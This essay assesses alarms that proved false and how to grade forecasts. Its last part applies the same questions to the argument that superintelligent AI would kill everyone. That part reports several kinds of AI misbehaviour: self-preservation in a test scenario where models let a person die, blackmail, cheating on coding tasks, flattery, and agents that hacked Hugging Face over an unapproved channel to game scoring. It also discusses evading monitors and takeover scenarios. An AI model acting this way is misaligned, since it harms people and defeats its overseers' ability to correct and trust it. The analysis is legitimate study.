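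Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 American packets had to carry a warning. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats doesn't operate in people. American regulators delayed approving irradiated food for about twenty years, although reviews found it safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungus to devastate the harvest again. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. Hansen and Tickner argue that at least the swine flu and saccharin decisions were reasonable on the evidence of the time. They may well be right, just as an estimate that an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting can be sound even if the asteroid misses.

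In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) thought counting false positives was an excellent idea but rejected the researchers' criteria for calling a risk real. By his account, they treated deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can classify a non-existent risk as real, which might be why the search found so few false positives. At least one entry supports him, since the researchers' list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe.

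Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others can try. They still conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced". That conclusion is too strong, because they could not settle 32 of the 88 cases.

### How the share moves

The two counts differ partly because Green and Armstrong ask whether a forecast came true, while Hansen and Tickner ask whether a regulation was unnecessary. The measles vaccine scare was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it led parents to leave their children unvaccinated, but it can't be a regulatory false positive because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

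The table below shows how the share of false alarms changes under different choices. The second row recodes seven of Green and Armstrong's cases as accurate: asbestos, lead in petrol, tobacco smoke, CFCs, radon, acid rain and mercury in fish. Hansen and Tickner class the last five as real risks.

| Cases counted | False | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong, as coded | 26 | 26 | 100% |
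| Green and Armstrong, seven cases recoded | 19 | 26 | 73% |
| Hansen and Tickner, all cases | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Hansen and Tickner, undecided cases dropped | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Hansen and Tickner, only real risks and false positives | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Hansen and Tickner, real risks and false positives, with unregulated alarms counted as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Hansen and Tickner, all undecided and unregulated cases counted as false | 47 | 88 | 53% |

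Cox's objection would change the figures again. If half of the 28 real risks belong with the undecided cases, that leaves 18 settled cases, of which 14 are real risks and four (22%) are false alarms.

Both pairs of researchers also set the burden of proof in a way that favours their own conclusion. Hansen and Tickner call an alarm false only if scientists are highly confident that there was no harm, so doubtful cases never count as false. Green and Armstrong give 0 to any effect they consider minor, so doubtful cases can easily count as false. For example, Green and Armstrong gave the alarm over power lines −1, Gelman would give it 0, and Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved.

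Even if everyone agreed on how to code each case, the samples would not give a base rate for alarms in general, because that requires a list drawn up without regard to how the alarms turned out. Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had already called false, so their list could not include warnings that everybody accepts as correct or alarms that faded without anyone writing about them. Their 5% is the share of those accusations that they upheld, not the share of all alarms that were false. Green and Armstrong asked for analogies to an alarm they already considered false, and screened the proposals when the outcomes were known, though they did make a point of asking people who believed in the climate alarm for examples.

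These figures are also hard to apply to climate change, because global warming is itself one of the 88 cases, and Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

### Mazur's thirty-one warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample. For *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a book of 2004, he took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971. He did not choose them himself. An earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected them for a book of 1977, when the science on many of them looked different. A review with the same title as the book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, gives the result: 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. (The magazine belongs to the institute whose press published the book, so its approval counts for little, but the numbers are Mazur's.)

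That makes 42% false. With only 31 cases, the margin of error runs from about 25% to 59%, even if they are a fair sample of controversies of that kind. The verdicts are also disputed. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of the alleged false alarms in their table to Mazur. They accepted none of the seven as false alarms, and they class two, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. Neither the amount of publicity nor hype from journalists or their sources made a difference.

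These are useful clues, but Mazur found them by searching for patterns in a few dozen cases, and someone would have to test them on new cases before relying on them. Carson is an awkward case because anyone applying his rules would have had two reasons to doubt her. She wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and a citizen, not as a scientist at an institution, and it appeared shortly after two other scares, a mistaken one over weedkiller on cranberries and a correct one over the drug thalidomide. The finding about publicity matters most for the argument over politics, because it means a loud campaign is poor evidence that a warning is false.

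### Ehrlich's famine and Simon's metals

The false alarm critics cite most often is about famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", a line quoted in Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The famines of that decade did not reach this scale. Ehrlich also expected the world's death rate to rise substantially, but it fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. The share of people in developing countries without enough to eat fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

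A kinder obituary, Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, calls the warnings overstated but plausible at the time. Perhaps they were, but Ehrlich said that famine would happen in a named decade and gave no probability, so he was making a definite forecast, which failed.

People often treat Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon as if it settled the same question. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2021), an economics blog, Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and bet that the price would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten in all, for the ten years from September 1980. Simon would pay any increase in the basket's price after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

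The winner of the Simon-Ehrlich bet depends heavily on the starting year. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98 (61.2%), with an average gain of 10.5%. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), found that Simon would have won bets starting in eight of the ten years of the 1980s but in only four of the 1990s.

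These recounts don't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity either. Neighbouring ten-year periods share nine years of prices, so the 98 bets contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of those ten. The choice of dates also matters. Stephen Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* leaves out tungsten and finds that by 2024 only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980. Measured from 1900, only copper and nickel had become cheaper. Wars, cartels and recessions also move metal prices, so prices over a single decade are weak evidence of whether the world is running out of anything.

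In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on a list of environmental and health conditions, and he refused. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again?*, conclude that Simon would have lost over the first decade, at least on the indicators that can be measured well. The companion article, also called *Care to Wager Again?*, adds that he would have done well on the direct measures of human welfare that he preferred. So each man tended to be right about the quantities he had chosen. The famine forecast was wrong, but none of these bets tested it.

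### Warnings that prevent what they predict

So far a forecast has counted as false if the harm did not occur. That is reasonable for an asteroid that no one tries to deflect. But people can act on a warning about famine or pollution, and their actions may have prevented the harm.

The sociologist Robert Merton described in a 1936 essay how publishing a prediction about society can change what people do and make the prediction less likely to come true. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton argued that Marx's preaching helped workers to organise, and that their unions slowed the process Marx had predicted. Merton later became better known for the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when a rumour that a bank is failing makes it fail. He pointed out that neither effect occurs in astronomy, because predicting the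 return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit.

Self-defeating prophecies undermine Green and Armstrong's coding in particular. They selected alarms that came with calls for strong action, and governments acted in 23 of the 26 cases. In those cases, disaster may have been absent because the danger was never there or because the action worked. The coders decided that no action had worked, but they could know this only if they knew what would have happened without it. They also complain that policies stayed in place after the disasters failed to appear, but one would expect the same of policies that prevent disasters, just as a city without cholera keeps treating its water.

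In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when technology puts humanity's future at stake, people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. He thought it would be very unjust to laugh at alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly, since they speak in order to prevent the disaster and having been wrong may be to their credit.

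Jonas claims only that a failed prophet may deserve credit. A prophet deserves it if the warning led people to prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened. His argument is a good reason not to mock every failed prophecy, but it doesn't show which prophets earned credit. It is about whether an alarm was worth raising, and an alarm can be worth raising even if its forecast is poor.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought that Jonas had left a problem unsolved. He argued that people know about many threats but don't really believe in them. They see a catastrophe they can still prevent as only one possibility among others, and if they do prevent it, it will never have been part of the future at all. In a 2002 book, he therefore proposed "enlightened doomsaying", which means treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and acting in response to it.

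Taken literally, this defeats itself, because if people respond successfully, the future they took as fixed won't occur. Dupuy's solution is to look for a description of the future that remains consistent with how people react to it. It must be credible and frightening enough to make them act, and it must include the chance that prevention fails by accident. He has in mind nuclear deterrence, which he argues keeps the peace only because war remains a real prospect.

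No one could grade the kind of forecast Dupuy proposes, though he may be right about how people think. The doomsayer is right if the catastrophe arrives, and if it doesn't, he can say that people reacted as they should and the accident hasn't happened yet. A conditional forecast ("if emissions continue, this will follow") avoids this problem, because preventing the condition doesn't make the forecast false. Dupuy would probably answer that people know such statements but don't believe them. Yet governments did act on a conditional forecast about the ozone layer.

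### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly revised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 7% in 1976 to more than 16% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole over Antarctica that none of these forecasts had included. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a near-complete ban on CFCs.

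The forecast of severe global ozone loss rests on models, since the worst did not happen. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting gases and production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues ran a model using the real weather of recent years. They estimated that without the Montreal Protocol, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

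Nobody can observe those worlds, but scientists can test the chemistry in this one. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the Antarctic hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose, as the theory required. The theory also implied that if chlorine declined, the hole would stop growing and slowly begin to heal. Chlorine has declined since the 1990s because people acted to reduce it, and the hole has shown signs of healing.

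The assumption of 3% growth is much less secure than the chemistry, because it is a guess about what companies and governments would have done. They would hardly have kept up that growth for 80 years while sunburn became a serious danger every summer, so the 67% is best read as the result of a policy that nobody would have kept to the end. But the treaty did prevent a large loss of ozone, and Green and Armstrong were wrong to code the CFC alarm as inaccurate.

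### The year 2000 problem

It is less clear whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted failures in power grids, banks and aircraft. Organisations spent roughly $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Unlike the ozone layer, the Y2K bug allows a rough comparison between countries that did more and less to prevent harm. Countries such as Italy and Russia did far less than the United States or Britain, and they had few serious problems either. The economist John Quiggin took this as evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary. His argument has gaps, because those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that suppliers had written for customers elsewhere. Even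 so, their experience is hard to reconcile with the predictions of general collapse.

The Y2K fault was real. Engineers could directly test the forecast that a system would fail unless repaired by setting the clock forward on a copy, and some systems did fail. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, a system with an undetected fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Forecasts that a particular system, such as a payroll system, would fail unless someone repaired it were therefore often correct, but the prediction that civilisation would fail unless every system was repaired was probably wrong.

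### When "it was averted" is an excuse

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecasters can say that their warning prevented it. That claim is credible only if there is evidence for it besides the absence of the disaster. The forecasters should have said in advance what would prevent the harm, and somebody must then have done it early enough and on a large enough scale. The claim is stronger if the early steps of the process were visible, as the chlorine was, or if places that did nothing fared worse.

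Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his defenders can't excuse the forecast by saying that such programmes prevented them. They often cite the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, which did feed many of the people he expected to starve. But plant breeders had begun that work in the 1940s, long before his book, and he had ruled out anything of the kind succeeding in time.

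The vaccination campaign of 1976 probably does not explain why the feared swine flu epidemic never came. Officials said vaccination would stop an epidemic, and they vaccinated 40 million people, but about 160 million Americans remained unvaccinated and the strain did not reappear that winter anywhere in the world.

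## Can a prediction be scientific if it cannot be tested in time?

Observers can check whether a famine happened or an asteroid missed, but they couldn't check a prediction of human extinction in the same way, because no one would be left to record it if it came true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make such a prediction about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

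### Conditional predictions and prophecies

Karl Popper held that scientific theories entail predictions that future observations might show to be false, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper*. His example was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and could have found that Einstein was wrong. Popper recalled that the result thrilled his circle of students in Vienna, who were also discussing Marx, Freud and Adler.

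Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis passes this test, at least in principle. If a company builds a superintelligence with today's methods and people are still alive long afterwards, the thesis is false. Nobody could ever confirm it, but Popper would not have objected to that, because he thought that passing tests never verifies a theory.

However, the thesis is hard to test in practice. It gives no time limit, so after ten peaceful years a defender could say that the superintelligence was still waiting, or that it wasn't really a superintelligence. And the only decisive test is to build one, which would cause the catastrophe if the thesis is true.

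Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists could make long-term prophecies only about systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system nearly meets these conditions. Human society doesn't, so Popper denied that success in predicting eclipses is a reason to expect revolutions to be predictable.

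The book's title is a conditional prediction. But its authors also claim that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", which is a prophecy in Popper's sense. Their warning depends on both claims.

Popper also argued that no society can predict its own history, because the growth of knowledge shapes history and no society can predict scientifically what it will know later. This applies to forecasts about alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals that its makers intend. In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. That is a forecast about future knowledge, and so is an optimist's forecast that researchers will solve it in time. The book makes only the more careful claim that the problem is too hard for anything like humanity's current knowledge and skill.

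Popper's argument proves less than he thought. Nobody can describe a discovery before someone makes it, but a drug company can forecast fairly well how many of its research projects will succeed. In a 1957 preface, which the blogger naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper also accepted that researchers can test social theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. His objection therefore applies mainly to confident claims about dates and outcomes, and researchers can still test parts of the argument behind a prediction.

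### Predictions of new facts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had misunderstood how scientists respond to failure. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers don't abandon Newton's theory. They suspect that the atmosphere distorted the observation, or they propose an unseen planet. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single predictions. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails.

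A programme is progressive if its theory leads people to discover facts they didn't expect, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust the theory to fit facts they already have. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades ahead, and it came back after both men had died. (Lakatos exaggerates when he says Halley calculated the return to the minute.) Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia instead, they found an explanation.

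Extinction can never be one of the new facts that earn a research programme its reputation, so a theory of AI catastrophe has to earn its reputation by predicting facts that appear earlier. Its record on these is mixed. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, or that systems with such abilities would be easy to make friendly. Barnett and colleagues add that when the evidence came in, Yudkowsky and Soares claimed their theory had always been compatible with it. If that is accurate, it resembles the after-the-fact explanations that Lakatos disliked in Marxism.

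But the programme has had some success. Since at least 2008, AI theorists have argued that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which several models, in an invented scenario, chose to preserve themselves by letting a person die. This result would have surprised most engineers in 2008. The success is only partial, because the experimenters built the scenario to provoke a conflict and the models had learned from text that includes many stories about machines that behave this way.

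Lakatos advised leniency towards young research programmes, which may need decades to produce results. He also thought it honest to keep working on a degenerating programme as long as its record stays public. This is good advice for a scientist choosing what to study, but it is less useful to a government that must decide now whether to restrict a technology.

### Scientific or well founded?

Larry Laudan (1983) argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that philosophers should stop looking for a line between science and everything else. He thought such a line would need conditions that all sciences meet and nothing else does, and he found that none of the proposed conditions worked. Popper's test, for example, counts flat-Earthers, Big Foot searchers and "the-world-is-about-to-enders" as scientific, so long as they name some observation that would change their minds. Requiring claims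 to be well tested fails too, since carpenters have better evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint than cosmologists have for some of their assumptions.

Laudan concluded that people had confused the question of what makes a belief scientific with the question of what makes it well founded. He considered only the second worth asking, and thought that words like "unscientific" merely express feelings. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argues that Laudan dismissed the problem of distinguishing science from non-science too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* reports that work on the problem has revived, partly because philosophers have stopped demanding strict conditions.

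For judging a single prediction, though, Laudan's advice seems right. Barnett and colleagues call the book's method "more theology than science", and say that belief in a flat Earth would not be theological, since it at least starts from observations. Their distinction places the flat Earth above the book on method, but it doesn't show which claim is better supported. If readers already know how well founded each step of the AI argument is, the label adds nothing.

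### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In a 1972 essay, *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but that science can't answer. One example was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. The question is clear, but answering it by direct experiment with 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a very rare reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

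Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is a trans-scientific question because the experiment is too dangerous to run, whereas the experiments Weinberg discussed were too large. He wanted scientists to speak about such questions and to say clearly where the science ends.

Scientists also have indirect methods. Biologists give mice large doses and extrapolate to small ones. Engineers measure how often pumps and valves fail, then combine the results into an estimate for the whole reactor. The extrapolation is the weak point in both cases, because small doses may work differently and an accident may follow a path the engineers did not think of. AI researchers have the same problem when they test present systems to learn about much more powerful ones.

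### How evidence changes a probability

Popper's test gives a yes or no, but partial evidence calls for degrees of belief. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%, however dramatic the evidence looks.

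The rule also stops people from counting only the evidence they like. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% probability, and a piece of evidence has a 60% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Seeing the evidence raises the probability to 18%, so not seeing it must lower the probability, to about 6%. Anyone who would have treated an AI system's misbehaviour as support for a theory of catastrophe has to treat good behaviour as evidence against it.

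The two changes needn't be the same size, however. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with dangerous goals behaves well in 95% of tests and a safe one in 99%. If we start with a 10% probability that a system is dangerous, one good result lowers it to 9.6%, but one bad result raises it to 36%. A hundred good results would lower it to about 0.2%, but only if the tests are independent. If a dangerous system would hide its goals in every test for the same reason, a hundred good results provide little more evidence than one. Much of the disagreement about current AI depends on whether the tests are independent.

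### Will companies build it?

The argument for AI catastrophe has five links, each of which assumes the ones before it. Companies build AI far more capable than people, its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, attempts to correct it fail, humans lose control, and everyone dies. If each link is 90% likely, the whole chain is 59% likely, and at 80% per link it is 33% likely. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which would require an average of about 99.9% per link. Yudkowsky has warned that multiplying probabilities this way can make almost anything look improbable, because people underestimate how much the early links raise the probability of the later ones and forget other routes to the same outcome. The warning is fair, but a total of 99.5% still leaves almost no room for doubt about any link.

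Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build superintelligence because some executives plan to do so and would profit from it, because AI systems could speed up AI research, and because nothing in physics limits intelligence to brains. A long halt in progress despite heavy spending would count against this prediction, but less than it should, because they predict superintelligence only "at some point" and set no deadline. Progress did not halt in 2025 or 2026, when AI systems took on longer and harder tasks in programming, mathematics and research.

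Progress of this kind is good evidence against the view that powerful AI was centuries away. But it doesn't help us choose between the predictions of Yudkowsky and Soares and those of Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize and also expect AI to become very powerful.

### Will its goals be the intended ones?

Engineers create a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, step by step, until it does well in training, a procedure known as gradient descent. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones.

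Barnett and colleagues object to comparing evolution with gradient descent. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel, and that a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too. Kraus adds that no engineer was there to pause evolution and try out test cases. These are good reasons to give the analogy less weight. But S.K., a LessWrong commenter, points out that upbringing is not very reliable either, and gives the example of sex outside marriage.

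Evidence against the link would include a method that reads a model's goals from its numbers and finds the intended ones, or models that behave the same way whether or not they could tell they were being watched. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares offer six lines of evidence for the link, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a test, regular cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update, and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler".

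Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are rare, and human rather than alien. S.K. answers that an obsession with spirals, which appeared in several chatbots, is alien enough, and that Grok's outburst followed a prompt written by an employee, not an attack by a hostile user. The argument over "alien" seems to be a distraction, because a developer who wanted a helpful assistant and got a flatterer has failed to instil the intended goal, however human flattery may be. The six cases support the claim that training often produces behaviour nobody intended, but they are much weaker support for "vanishingly unlikely", because most models mostly behave as their developers wanted.

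Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to that good behaviour because companies trained the models to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would let us suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Their example relies on what people already know about coworkers. Hardly anyone poisons an office, and nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming kind. But Barnett and colleagues are right that claiming a hidden motive requires specific evidence, not just the possibility of one.

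More specific evidence came in August 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in July. OpenAI had been testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, on hacking exercises. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the exercise was scored.

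This is clear evidence that capable systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend. It is weaker evidence of a drive to harm people, since the agents apparently attacked a company for a test score. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the intended task, among the most plausible future risks. The incident is therefore consistent with their view too, but its scale is harder to square with their confidence that developers can patch such problems as they appear.

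### Will correction fail?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work on the first try once it is strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, whose faults often show up only after launch.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a sharp gap exists. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much more obedient because the company released them, found faults and fixed them. Kraus also finds the sharp gap unexplained. He suspects it refers to a sudden jump like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence, and he thinks weaker AI systems might help researchers align stronger ones.

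Gradual progress gives engineers more chances to correct a system, but only if its faults are visible at each stage. S.K. argues that the best current models can probably detect when they are being tested, and that a model with no prospect of escape may have no reason to try. If so, tests on weak systems will miss the faults that matter most. S.K. also cites a story in which a fictional company improves its AI step by step and still loses control of it. The story illustrates how correction could fail, but it is not evidence that correction fails in practice.

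Evidence against this link would include repairs that keep working in each more capable generation, and a record of engineers finding dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Developers have repaired a good deal, including ChatGPT's flattery. OpenAI also contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but traced the attack to them only after it was over. Correction partly worked, because people could still switch the agents off, but isolation and monitoring had not prevented the harm.

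### Will humans lose control, and will everyone die?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 fighting a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find weapons that nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story in which an AI called Sable steals its own code, starts a pandemic and takes over the world.

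Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Sable succeeds partly because its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and no one suspects an AI even after years of plague. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would hinder it, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more powerful system writes. Other advanced systems might also oppose it, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

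One could test this in part by letting very capable systems attack well-defended targets in a closed setting. Repeated failure, even as the systems improved, would count against the link. The Hugging Face incident counts in its favor, because it showed that many agents can work together without permission against an outside target. But it was very far from a seizure of power. The agents depended on computers that people owned and could turn off, and S.K. concedes that no known model could survive without people or take over. Both sides therefore expect no AI takeover to have happened yet, so its absence is hardly evidence for either.

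Almost nothing observable today bears on whether loss of control would lead to everyone's death. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with strange purposes to use the Earth's resources for them and to have no reason to keep people alive. But a system that had taken control might need people to run its power stations for a long time, or might leave them some land because doing so would use almost none of its resources. The outcome depends on the goals of a system that doesn't exist. This is the most trans-scientific part of the argument, and a reader can accept the other four links and still be very unsure about this one.

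### Is the argument unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory that only concerns future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

They also say that the theory most naturally predicts AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing so. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier complaint. If the friendliness of today's models counts against the theory, then the theory made a prediction about them that failed. The complaint that supporters reinterpret the theory after each surprise is more accurate. Lakatos's term for this is degeneration, and one can settle the accusation by comparing what supporters wrote before and after language models appeared.

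Some defenders reply that whether a theory can be tested depends on what its rivals predict. Two doctors might agree that a tumour will grow for a year but disagree about whether it will then stop. A scan after six months could refute both of them, but not just one. Similarly, a pessimist and an optimist might both expect capable, mostly friendly AI for the next few years. If the pessimist's theory can't be tested in that period, neither can the optimist's.

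This is a good answer to anyone who demands tests from only one side, but the two sides are not fully symmetrical. No number of uneventful years can refute "it will happen some day", while one event would refute "it will never happen". Bayes' rule reduces this difference, because each uneventful year lowers the probability of a disaster that might have happened by then, but the drop is very small if the theory predicts the danger later. Two equally untestable views also need not be equally probable, so the doctors' patient would still want to know how often such tumours stop growing.

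Critics also argue that a theory strong enough to justify near-certainty should predict more than the final disaster. The astronomers who estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 might hit Earth could also predict its position in the sky on a given night, and they would have lost credibility if they had been wrong. Defenders answer that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves.

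We can confidently predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess because it has played an enormous number of games, and the rules determine who its opponent is and what counts as winning. A contest with a superintelligence would have no such record or agreed rules, and it may not be a contest between two sides at all. The chess example therefore shows that some outcomes can be predicted confidently, but not that this one can. It is a reasonable basis for worry, but to justify near-certainty the pessimists would need some record of shorter-term predictions that they got right and their rivals got wrong.

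### Two sets of nearer predictions

Two works from April 2025 made nearer-term predictions, although neither tests the whole chain. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company builds increasingly capable AI agents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public bodies are slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous.

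| Link | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems | An AI better than the best human programmers by early 2027 | Gradual progress, with large effects only over decades |
| Unintended goals | They develop as training rewards success more than honesty | Faults of an ordinary kind that engineers can reduce |
| Correction | Overseers notice the problem very late | Testing, monitoring and regulation mostly work |
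| Control | In one of two endings, AI takes over | People and institutions keep control |
| Extinction | Follows the takeover in that ending | Too speculative to guide policy |

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025, and a review in early 2026 found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the expert AI programmer that the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. The forecasters reviewed their own work, but they had published the predictions beforehand, so anyone can grade them again. The scenario was too fast by about half, which is a real error but a much smaller one than expecting no progress.

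This grade mostly measures capability. A perfect score for 2025 would have been little evidence of whether an AI can escape correction or would kill anyone, just as accurate forecasts of rising carbon dioxide would not show how much harm the warming does. The scenario does contain at least one checkable claim about correction, the assumption that the systems that automate AI research will no longer reason in text people can read. S.K. quotes its authors' admission that if such systems still think mostly in honest English, developers will notice bad goals much more easily and the story becomes more optimistic.

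Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are more about control. They expect slow adoption to give people time to find faults before handing important decisions to AI, and we can check this by watching how much authority hospitals, banks and armies give it. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which is specific enough to score.

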